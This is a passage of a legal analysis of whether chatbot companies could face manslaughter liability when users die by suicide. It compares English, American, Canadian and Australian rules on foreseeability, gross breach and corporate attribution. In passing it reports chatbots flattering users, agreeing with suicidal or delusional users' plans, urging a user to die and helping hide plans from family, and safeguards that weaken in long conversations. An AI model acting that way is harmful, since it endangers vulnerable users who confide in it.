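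The Court of Appeal made the test considerably harder to meet in *Regina v Rose (Honey)* (2017). Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly. A proper examination would have revealed signs of fluid building up on his brain, and he died of the condition five months later. The court quashed her conviction because the risk was not obvious from what she knew, and it did not count what she would have known had she examined him properly. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, observes that the risk must have been obvious to the defendant, and that it is not enough that it ought to have been.

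*Rose* has the awkward implication that an AI company's engineer who reads a flagged conversation and ignores it may be guilty of manslaughter, while one who decides not to read flagged conversations at all may avoid liability, however alarming they are.

The risk of death must also have been serious and obvious at the time of the breach. This is one of the six elements that prosecutors have had to prove since *Broughton* (2020), as Adams (2021) sets out in *Aspects of Gross Negligence Manslaughter*. *Broughton* concerned a man whose girlfriend became fatally ill at a music festival after taking a drug he had given her. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2020), the prosecution had to show that her condition had become obviously dangerous and that he was in breach of duty at that point. In a chatbot case, a model might be released in May and a user become suicidal in September.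 A prosecutor who blamed an engineer for the release would have to explain what made the risk of death obvious in May, and would often find it easier to blame someone who ignored an alert in September.

The closest case to a chatbot death is that of Megan Lee, a 15-year-old who ordered a takeaway online from the Royal Spice in Lancashire in December 2016. Her friend typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. Harun Rashid, whom the jury found to be the manager, saw the note but did not take it very seriously. Mohammed Kuddus, who owned the business and cooked part of the meal, never saw it. The food contained peanut protein, and Megan died two days after eating it. A jury convicted both men of manslaughter.

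In *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019), Kuddus argued that there had been no serious and obvious risk to the victim, Megan, because her doctors thought her allergy was mild. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It held that the relevant risk was to the class of people to whom he owed the duty, in this case people with nut allergies, unless the defendant had special knowledge of the victim. An AI company's executive would therefore gain little by showing that a particular user had seemed unlikely to carry out a threat of suicide, if people who make such threats are generally at serious risk.

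But the court quashed Kuddus's conviction because no one had told him about the allergy. He should have had a system for dealing with allergic customers, and he could foresee that one might order a meal, but the court considered foresight of "only a chance that the risk of death might arise" insufficient. The judges left open the possibility that failing to introduce a protective system could be manslaughter "in an appropriate case". They also noted that an owner without a proper system would still be guilty of the safety and food offences to which Kuddus had pleaded guilty.

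### What the company must foresee

In its guidance, the CPS takes the view that prosecutors need not prove a serious and obvious risk of death in a corporate manslaughter case, because a company is an inanimate body and cannot foresee anything. Evidence that staff saw the danger, or should have, helps to show a gross breach but is not essential.

If that is right, a company that chose to remain ignorant could not rely on *Rose*. A decision not to have anyone read flagged conversations is a decision about how to manage the business, and the jury could treat it as part of the breach. The jury could take the same view of a failure to create a safety system of the kind missing at the Royal Spice.

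The CPS could be wrong, however. It cites a 1996 Law Commission report and two cases from the early 2000s for this point, all of which predate the Act. It also acknowledges that judges often direct juries in corporate cases using the language of the common-law offence, and a defendant would surely ask for the rest of the common-law test too. Even if the CPS is right, foreseeability still matters, because a duty of care arises only if harm is reasonably foreseeable, and the jury may have to consider how great a risk of death the company's failings posed.

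### Foreseeability in American law

The American Model Penal Code requires a substantial and "unjustifiable" risk for both recklessness and criminal negligence, which lets a jury weigh the benefits of taking the risk. An AI company would point in its defence to the lonely or suicidal people its chatbot has helped. But the jury should judge the particular decision that created the danger. If the company could have tested long conversations for another two weeks before release, the relevant benefit is whatever it gained by releasing two weeks earlier, not the whole value of chatbots.

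*People v. Warner-Lambert* (1980) shows how demanding the foreseeability requirement can be. Warner-Lambert made chewing gum at a New York City factory where a powder used in production hung in the air and settled on surfaces. Its insurer had warned that the dust could explode. In November 1976 it did, killing six workers. A grand jury indicted the company and several managers for reckless manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. New York's highest court dismissed the charges because knowing about the explosive dust was not enough for liability, and the evidence did not show that anyone could have foreseen what immediately triggered the explosion.

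A chatbot company in New York would rely heavily on this decision. It could admit that it knew some users were suicidal and that its safeguards were imperfect, and still argue that nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence of messages that preceded a death. Prosecutors would describe the trigger more broadly. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. If a user died after that date and a long conversation had weakened the safeguards, OpenAI would already have described the mechanism publicly. Warner-Lambert had a general warning about dust but, in the court's view, no comparable warning about the trigger.

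Courts elsewhere don't necessarily require so much. In *Commonwealth v. Godin* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a fireworks manufacturer after an explosion killed three of his workers, even though the prosecution had not proved exactly what set it off.

### A million users at risk

OpenAI's own figures illustrate why the kind of foresight matters so much. The share of weekly users who show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15%, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). That gives:

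0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The same percentage of a billion weekly users would be 1.5 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate might change materially.

Suicide kills roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, about 72,000 would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. Altman made a similar estimate, of about 1,500 a week, in an interview in September 2025. These figures include all suicides among users, whether or not ChatGPT caused them, but they mean OpenAI can be virtually certain that some of its users will die by suicide in any given week.

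But a user picked at random has only about a 1 in 570,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given week. The risk is much higher for users who reveal suicidal plans, though nobody has published a reliable figure. If a tenth of the 1,400 weekly deaths, or 140, occurred among the 1.2 million who reveal such plans, the risk to each of them would be about 1 in 8,600 that week, more than 60 times the average.

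Homicide law is mostly concerned with the risk to the person who died, or to a fairly narrow class that includes that person. Being certain that somebody will die is rarely enough for liability. A company building a long tunnel may predict from past projects that a worker will be killed, but it isn't guilty of manslaughter if it takes every sensible precaution and a worker still dies. But the prediction makes a missing precaution harder to excuse. A firm that expects fatal falls and doesn't provide harnesses is in a much worse legal position than one that had no reason to expect them.

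In English law, whether the risk was serious and obvious in a case against an individual defendant would probably depend on how the court defined the class of people at risk. The risk is remote for ChatGPT users as a whole, but it might meet the test for users who have disclosed a plan to kill themselves. *Kuddus* suggests using the narrower class, at least once someone at the company knows that a user belongs to it. Before that, knowing the company's statistics is very much like a restaurateur knowing that an allergic customer may place an order. No court has said what percentage makes a risk "serious", and the 1 in 8,600 in the example might not be enough.

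An alert on a particular account is different because it can play the same role as the note reading "nuts, prawns". But alerts are often wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If software caught 90% of the 1.2 million users who show suicidal intent and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly. Only about 12% of the alerts would be right. A single alert of this quality is weak evidence that anyone is in danger, and no company could have a clinician read 9 million conversations a week.

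Repeated alerts would be harder to dismiss as a false alarm than a single one, particularly if they become more severe or the user names a date. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools, when applied to the Brooks transcripts, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Companies can also use checks that take little computing power to decide which conversations need more demanding ones. OpenAI already does something similar. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that detects signs of acute distress and automatically passes those parts of a conversation to a model better suited to handling them.

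Company policy largely determines what happens after an alert. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI referred suicidal users to crisis lines and reserved human review for potential harm to others. Such a policy can be defended on respectable grounds, including privacy and the risk that people will stop confiding if they expect a visit from the police. Human review can also be inadequate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If a reviewer never opened a flagged conversation, the prosecution would have to show that the alert alone counted as the company's knowledge.

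### What makes a breach gross

Judges often supplement the Act's definition of a gross breach with the common-law formula that the conduct must be "truly, exceptionally bad". In *Misra*, the Court of Appeal approved a jury direction that even very serious mistakes are nowhere near enough for manslaughter. A terrible chatbot reply would therefore rarely amount to a gross breach on its own. The prosecution would need to show that the company had dealt appallingly with a danger it knew about or should have investigated.

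Section 8 of the Act requires jurors to consider whether the company broke any health and safety legislation relating to the breach and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. Such legislation includes any UK statutory provision dealing with health and safety matters, including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Prosecutors could argue that a chatbot company had broken section 3 of the 1974 Act. They might also cite the Online Safety Act 2023, which contains duties about content that encourages suicide. The defence would reply that the 2023 Act regulates online content rather than health and safety, and that as originally passed it did not cover every chatbot.

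Jurors may also consider health and safety guidance, but only if it comes from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation. Very little such guidance exists for general-purpose chatbots. This part of section 8 is therefore much more useful in a case about a building site, where manuals explain how to support a trench, than in one about a chatbot's conversation with a user in despair.

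The most useful part for prosecutors is probably the reference to "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that were likely to have encouraged a failure to comply with safety legislation or produced tolerance of it. Jurors may also consider anything else they think relevant, and the CPS mentions near misses, cost cutting and failure to follow the company's own written procedures. An email in which a manager dismissed suicide warnings as bad for growth could be more damaging than any single transcript.

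OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows what public evidence of this kind might look like. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because users in trials seemed to like it. It also had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. A prosecutor would call this a near miss and a sign that OpenAI valued popularity over caution. OpenAI could answer that it reversed the change quickly and explained the mistake in public, as a responsible company should.

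### The benchmark a jury would use

Jurors need some idea of what could reasonably be expected of a company before they can decide that it fell far below that standard. Expert witnesses can describe good practice and how far the company departed from it, but they can't simply tell the jury that the breach was gross. In medical cases, a doctor who acted as a responsible body of doctors would have is not negligent at all. The AI industry has no comparable profession with long-established methods for handling a suicidal user, so the experts would probably include psychiatrists, software engineers and safety management specialists, who may disagree.

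A company's own standards are an obvious place to start. OpenAI has written detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, and in October 2025 it reported how often its models complied with them. An automated system scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each test.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-5, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
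| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers in a set of 630 responses about suicide and self-harm. The company reported reliability above 95% in a separate test of long conversations.

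A prosecutor could not multiply the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million users to show that ChatGPT mishandled more than 100,000 suicidal people in a week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and an answer could fail without being dangerous. But OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, so the results are not independent proof of safety.

The improvement in two months shows that the company was working on the problem, but it also suggests that a much safer model had been feasible, at least for users in a delusional state. American courts generally don't allow evidence of later improvements to prove earlier negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from making them. Courts do sometimes allow such evidence to show that an improvement was feasible.

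In an independent study published in August 2025, researchers led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research institute, asked 13 clinicians to rate the riskiness of 30 questions about suicide. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, producing 9,000 answers. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that the clinicians considered most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The study used single questions, so it could not detect the gradual weakening of safeguards alleged in many of the complaints.

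In 2026, Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing in which it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that guardrails in the service were not working as promised. Days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a failure that could matter greatly in a prosecution, because a parent who has been told to expect an alert may reasonably take silence as a good sign. A company that has received such findings would struggle to claim that it did not know about the defect, and its response over the following weeks might matter more than the original failure.

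New US state laws provide another benchmark. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. A similar Californian law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish details of it. These laws are not "health and safety legislation" under the UK Act, because its definition covers only UK statutes, but an English jury could still treat them as relevant. They are of limited use as a benchmark because they require so little. A company could comply with much of the law by displaying a crisis-line number every time a user mentioned suicide, even if the rest of each reply made the situation worse.

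Competitors' practices can show which precautions were possible. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Another company could no longer claim that nobody in the industry would consider such a restriction, but it could argue that Character.AI's service, which is built around role-play, carried unusual risks.

### Whether the lack of a settled standard is a defence

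An AI company could argue with good reason that experts had not agreed on how a chatbot should talk to a suicidal person. When clinicians rated responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some might think a chatbot should keep a distressed user talking, while others would want it to end the conversation and insist on human help. A jury should not convict a company of manslaughter for choosing one reasonable approach over another. There are also technical limits, and in a 2026 update about recognising danger from earlier messages, OpenAI called detecting risks that emerge over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

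Clinicians may disagree about difficult replies, but it is hard to imagine a responsible one defending a chatbot that urged a user to die or helped him hide his plans from his family. Testing a product before release, investigating repeated alerts and repairing a safeguard known to be broken are ordinary management duties in any dangerous business, and a company can carry them out without a settled theory of suicide prevention.

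The law has never required a written standard before a jury can find gross negligence. The doctors in *Misra* argued that the offence was too vague to be compatible with human rights law, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Following common industry practice is not always a defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that the crews would have heard about if they had had working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

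Manslaughter requires much more than ordinary negligence, so following common practice is still likely to count heavily in a company's favour, especially in the early cases. An English decision on industrial deafness, *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), suggests that a court might give common practice less weight over time. The judge did not blame shipyards for following the general practice of ignoring noise before 1963. By then, official advice and suitable ear protection were available, so he held the shipyards negligent for doing nothing after that date.

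There is no equally clear date for chatbots. In March 2023, when the Belgian man died, a small company could plausibly say that it had not expected anyone to kill himself after talking to its app. By the end of October 2025, families had sued two major chatbot companies over suicides, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations and published an estimate of how many users were at risk. OpenAI already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm, but it announced only that month that it would add other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests. For a death in 2025, a gross breach might therefore be easier to prove if the user was suicidal than if he was delusional, like Soelberg.

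## Attributing fault to the company

The rules of attribution are easy to apply when the owner of a three-person building firm orders a worker into an unsupported trench. They are much harder to apply to a chatbot, because hundreds of people may have shaped it. Some chose the training data, while others rated answers, wrote the system instructions, or set the alert threshold or launch date. None of them chose the reply that a user read shortly before dying, and each may have done their job fairly well. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, relates this to the problem of "many hands", a term from business ethics for a bad outcome to which so many people contributed that nobody is clearly responsible.

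Whether a company is found at fault can depend on which rule the court applies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company builds and runs a popular chatbot. Three weeks before the release of a new model, its safety team reports that in test conversations of more than 200 messages, the model often stopped offering crisis information and sometimes agreed with a simulated user's plan to die. The team asks for a six-week delay. The head of the chatbot product reads the report and releases the model on schedule. The chief executive and the board see only a one-page summary that describes the problem as "minor issues in extended use". Two months later, a user in England dies by suicide after a conversation of several hundred messages.

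Even if the company owed this user a duty of care and prosecutors can prove that the release caused the death, they still have to show that somebody's failing can be attributed to the company.

### The directing mind

Under the traditional English rule, the identification doctrine, a company commits an offence that requires fault only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" commits it. That person is usually a director. The leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), concerned a shop that advertised cheap washing powder when it had only full-price packs left. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was too junior to be Tesco's directing mind, as Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) explains.

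The doctrine's best-known failure followed the sinking of a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. In March 1987 the ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Some of the company's captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea. A public inquiry concluded that the company was infected from top to bottom with the "disease of sloppiness".

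Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit the offence, an important ruling at the time. But in October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit P&O because the evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine the failings of several managers to prove the company's guilt. Widespread carelessness in a company could make it harder to find one person who was sufficiently to blame.

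Parsons (2026), in *Senior managers beware…*, notes that manslaughter prosecutions under the doctrine could succeed only against small companies. In 1994 OLL, a small company that ran an activity centre, became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers drowned on one of its canoe trips. Its managing director was closely involved in its work.

In a fraud case against Barclays, the High Court held in 2018 that even the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for a deal with Qatari investors, because they lacked full authority to conclude it on their own. The prosecution's own case was that the board hadn't known the true nature of the arrangements, and this helped the bank. Red Lion Chambers says the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, was concerned that companies with complicated structures and less involved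 boards were less likely to be liable.

The company in the invented example would probably avoid liability under the identification doctrine. The product head is unlikely to count as its directing mind, and the executives who might count saw only a reassuring page. A bland summary would therefore protect the company better than an honest one, unless prosecutors could show that the executives had deliberately arranged to be kept uninformed.

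### Senior management under the 2007 Act

Parliament passed the 2007 Act largely to deal with this problem. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) describe an offence that depends on gross negligence in how the organisation is run rather than on the guilt of individuals. The CPS accepts that prosecutors can add together the failings of several people, which they could not do in the P&O case.

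Senior management's part in the failings must be a "substantial element" of the breach, but it need not be gross in itself. The CPS takes "substantial" to mean more than trivial but less than total. Jurors could therefore find that the product head's decision and the executives' lack of curiosity were each bad but not criminal, and still convict the company because they found the system as a whole appalling.

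The Act defines senior management as the people who play significant roles in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or "a substantial part" of the organisation's activities. It does not explain how to measure a substantial part. Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) contrasts the CPS's example of a regional manager, which seems to depend on the size of the region, with official notes on similar wording in a newer Act, which emphasise how important an activity is to the organisation.

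The person in charge of ChatGPT at OpenAI would surely qualify as senior management on either approach. The manager of a romantic chatbot character at Meta might not, since that character is a tiny part of Meta's business. The same decision could therefore count as a senior management decision at a start-up but not at a very large company. Prosecutors of a very large company would have to look further up the hierarchy, for example at whoever decided that such products could launch without a safety review.

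In the invented example, the product head probably belongs to senior management, so the Act's test looks fairly easy to meet. The company's best argument would be that this was one bad decision by one person. The CPS warns that a one-off failure may not be enough, because the Act addresses how senior managers run the organisation. Prosecutors would want to know who had shortened the safety report, whether the safety team could appeal to someone above the product head, and whether the company had ever delayed a launch for safety reasons. If the company had released three earlier models in the same way, it would be hard to argue that the fourth release was a one-off failure.

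Few recent convictions show how the test works in a very large company. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) lists cases against a guttering firm, two waste companies, an estate company, an animal feed producer, a nursery and UK Athletics. The case against the feed producer, Greenfeeds, is the most useful comparison. Two of its workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, and the judge found that the company had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. But Greenfeeds didn't have layers of product managers and executives between the warning and the person who could act on it.

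### Section 250 and the unsettled position of manslaughter

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has provided another way to attribute a crime to a company. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. The definition of a senior manager closely follows the 2007 Act's. Section 250 replaced a 2023 provision that covered only economic crimes, and Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in May that nobody had brought a case under that provision. Courts therefore have almost no precedents to follow.

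A manager can act within their authority even when committing a crime the company never permitted. In an example from official guidance, a company is liable for fraud when its finance chief lies about its accounts, because making statements about the accounts is part of the job. Deciding when to release a chatbot is also part of a product head's job, so authority would not be hard to establish in the invented example. Having reasonable procedures would not give the company a defence, as Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out.

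If the product head were guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, section 250 would appear to make the company guilty as well. But section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* abolished that offence "in its application to corporations", and Parliament has not repealed section 20. It is unsettled whether section 250 has in effect revived the offence for companies.

Kingsley Napley and Travers Smith both advise that a company can now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter through a senior manager, but neither firm discusses section 20. The academic lawyer Jeremy Horder foresaw part of the difficulty at the bill stage. In *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, he imagines a careful ferry company whose senior manager is drunk, presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep. The company would probably not be guilty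 under the 2007 Act, because the disaster resulted from an individual's blunder and not from how senior management ran the business. Horder thought it would be guilty of manslaughter under the bill. He saw no good reason for this, since the same mistake by a junior manager would not make the company guilty, and he called for an amendment. According to Slaughter and May, the provision passed unchanged.

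Prosecutors could rely on the plain words of section 250, which cover any offence a senior manager commits. Individuals, including managers, can still commit gross negligence manslaughter. Section 250(2) also gives prosecutors some support. It excuses an organisation from an offence it could not have committed by its own conduct, but only if all the conduct took place outside the UK. This suggests Parliament expected section 250 to make organisations guilty of some offences they could not otherwise commit, at least when part of the conduct was in the UK.

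A company would reply that section 20 deals specifically with corporate manslaughter and should prevail over a general rule about all crimes. Section 250 repeals the 2023 provisions it replaces but does not mention section 20. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* state that prosecutions for corporate manslaughter "will in future fall under this legislation". English courts are also reluctant to find that one Act has repealed part of another by implication. The wording of section 250 probably gives prosecutors a slight advantage, but relying on it alone would be a considerable risk. They could reduce that risk by charging corporate manslaughter as well.

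A bereaved family might prefer section 250 because the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a charge of corporate manslaughter, but not to one of gross negligence manslaughter. Relatives could therefore try to prosecute the company privately, although the Director could take over the case and stop it. Lawyers at a meeting summarised by Red Lion Chambers were concerned that section 250 might encourage "activist" prosecutions.

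The value of section 250 would depend on what the product head knew. Prosecutors would have to prove that the product head personally committed manslaughter, including that there was a serious and obvious risk of death. If the product head had not read the safety report, *Rose*, the optometrist's case, might well prevent a conviction, and there would then be no offence to attribute to the company. Under the 2007 Act, a jury could still blame the company for a system that let the report go unread. Section 250 is therefore most useful against a company that was generally well run but had one senior manager who ignored a known danger.

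Section 250 covers companies incorporated abroad, but section 250(2) seems to excuse such a company if all the relevant conduct took place in California and section 20 means that a company cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter by its own conduct. Prosecutors could argue that some of the conduct took place in England because the company supplied its chatbot there. They would not need this argument for corporate manslaughter, whose only territorial requirement is that the victim suffered the fatal harm in the UK. Section 250 also applies only to conduct since it came into force, so it cannot be used for most of the deaths reported so far.

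### Employees' crimes and collective knowledge in the United States

American federal law makes it easier to attribute an employee's crime to a company. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. It may be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent disobeyed his instructions by threatening a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business, and an appeal court still upheld the company's conviction under competition law.

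Homicide is usually a matter of state law, however, and not all states go so far. For most serious offences, the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Such an agent has enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be assumed to represent company policy. The product head in the invented example would probably qualify, and they launched the model to benefit the company. If they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that users would die and ignored it, the company could be guilty of manslaughter under either rule.

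Convicting the company would be much harder if no one person knew all the relevant facts. Suppose the product head never received the safety report and knew only the launch date. An engineer knew that safeguards failed in long conversations, and a data analyst knew that many suicidal users talked to the chatbot for hours. Each of the three might be innocent, or at most a little careless. Prosecutors would have to persuade the court to combine what they knew.

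One starting point for attributing fault to a company is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank filed no reports. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the reporting rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that large companies divide information among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

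The highest court in Massachusetts refused to extend this reasoning to manslaughter in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing home resident who used a wheelchair was supposed to wear a device that would stop her from leaving through the front doors. Staff had accidentally left the doctor's order for the device off an updated treatment record. In 2004 she went outside without it, fell down the front steps and died. Prosecutors wanted to combine the conduct and knowledge of several employees because they might not be able to prove any one of them guilty.

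The court held that a corporation could not be guilty of involuntary manslaughter unless at least one of its employees was. Employees' knowledge of facts can be combined fairly naturally, since one person may know an amount and another a rule. But wanton or reckless conduct involves a person's response to a danger, and several people who each make an innocent mistake do not become reckless when a court considers their conduct together.

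*Life Care* is binding only in Massachusetts, but it is probably the most damaging precedent for a prosecutor who can show only scattered mistakes. The missing treatment order in that case resembles an alert that one team's software generates and another team never sees. The decision protects companies from liability for bad luck, but it also gives them little incentive to make sure that warnings reach someone who can act on them. Prosecutors could still charge the company if they found a manager who knew that warnings were not reaching the right people and did not fix the system.

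### Senior officers in Canada and corporate culture in Australia

Canada has a compromise for crimes of negligence. Prosecutors can combine the acts and omissions of several "representatives", a term that includes employees, agents and contractors. They must also show that the senior officer responsible for the relevant part of the business, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. A court could combine the engineer's and analyst's failings, then ask whether the product head had done anything to ensure that someone put such information together.

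The definition of a senior officer includes anyone responsible for managing "an important aspect" of the organisation's activities, even if they don't work at head office. In the Metron Construction case, which concerned four deaths in Toronto, the senior officer was a site supervisor. The head of an AI product would meet the definition more easily.

Australia's federal Criminal Code is better suited to the chatbot example than any of these rules. For offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can prove corporate fault by showing that a "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes the attitudes, policies and practices in the part of the company where the activity took place, so a company with a reckless product division could still be at fault even if its legal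 department acted responsibly.

For negligence, the Code allows a jury to consider the company's conduct as a whole. Relevant evidence includes a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying information to the people in the company who need it. A fairly clear example would be a safety report reduced to one reassuring line in an executive summary. These rules would rarely apply to a chatbot death, because state manslaughter law has mostly not adopted them. Courts have also had few opportunities to decide what "corporate culture" means in practice.

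The Australian law professor Elise Bant goes further, arguing in her theory of "systems intentionality" that a company reveals its state of mind through the systems it adopts and operates. A bank whose process repeatedly charges customers for nothing may intend those charges, even if no director thought about them. On this theory, a court would look at how the chatbot company made release decisions. If its process always put the launch date ahead of unresolved safety findings, the company would have knowingly accepted that risk, whoever signed off the release.

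The theory works well for practices that continue for months, such as sending every suicide alert to an unread mailbox. It is less convincing for unexpected effects. A company that trains a model to be friendly has adopted a system for doing so, but doesn't necessarily intend the model to agree with a delusional user. The company's state of mind would look different if its tests had revealed the problem and it had changed nothing.

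The table compares the rules on two versions of the invented case. In both of them, the prosecution has proved duty and causation.

| Rule | Product head read the safety report and shipped | Warnings were scattered and never reached the product head |
|---|---|---|
| English identification doctrine | Company probably not at fault | Company not at fault |
| UK: 2007 Act | Company probably at fault if the breach was gross | Possible, if senior managers had organised reporting very badly |
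| UK: section 250 | Possible, if the product head is guilty of manslaughter and section 250 covers it | Company probably not at fault |
| US: vicarious liability | Company at fault if the product head is guilty | Company not at fault unless another employee is guilty |
| US: Model Penal Code | Company at fault if the product head is guilty and senior enough | Company probably not at fault |
| US: collective knowledge | Unnecessary | Rejected for manslaughter in Massachusetts |
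| Canada: senior-officer rule | Company probably at fault | Possible, if a senior officer was seriously at fault |
| Australia: federal Code | Company probably at fault, but rarely a suitable homicide offence | Possible, with the same difficulty |
| Systems intentionality | Depends on whether the decision followed the company's usual process | Strongest if the company routinely let warnings go astray |

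### Whether a chatbot's reply is the company's act

Under all of these rules, courts look for fault in people or in the systems they run. Prosecutors might prefer to treat the chatbot as something like an employee. If a human adviser employed by the company had told a suicidal customer to die, a court would have little difficulty treating the adviser's words as the company's. Prosecutors could argue that replacing the adviser with software should not change the result.

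Krook sees serious obstacles to treating AI as an offender. Current law regards it as software or property, with no legal personality, no capacity to "act" in the legal sense and no mind that could be guilty. Vicarious liability transfers an employee's offence to the employer, but on this view an AI commits no offence that could be transferred to the company.

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that the algorithms a company uses can form part of its mind, much as a notebook can serve as part of a forgetful person's memory. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he argued that a company that controls an algorithm and uses it for its own benefit should answer for the algorithm's misconduct as it would for an employee's. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and charges for subscriptions seems to meet both conditions. But Diamantis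 was arguing for a change in the law, and no criminal court has convicted a company of homicide on this basis.

Civil decisions support part of his argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of its website. But the case involved a small refund and ordinary negligence. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court determined what a trading program "knew" by looking at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote it.

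It seems reasonable to attribute a chatbot's words to the company, because the company chose to provide them to the public. Treating those words as the company's conduct would help prosecutors argue that it did something rather than merely failed to help. The chatbot has no guilty mind, so prosecutors would still have to find fault elsewhere, most likely in the people who decided how to train, test and monitor the model. The chatbot's good replies would also count as the company's conduct. In the Raine case, OpenAI could claim credit for the times it says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help.

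Treating everything a model processes as the company's knowledge is much less attractive. OpenAI would then "know" about more than a million people a week who reveal suicidal thoughts or plans, even where no employee had read their messages and no software had raised an alert. Courts would find it nearly impossible to distinguish a company that had ignored a specific warning from one that simply had very many users. The case is stronger for counting alerts that the company designed its software to produce, because the company has already decided that such messages deserve attention. A court might reasonably refuse to let the company avoid that knowledge by leaving the alerts unread.

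### Developers, deployers and parent companies

The invented company both built the model and ran the chatbot, but in reality different companies often do these jobs. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a deployer, a small company that offers virtual friends to lonely people. The developer knows from its tests that safeguards weaken after a few hundred messages, but assumes that most customers will use the model for short office tasks. The deployer knows that its users talk to the chatbot all night, but doesn't know about the test results.

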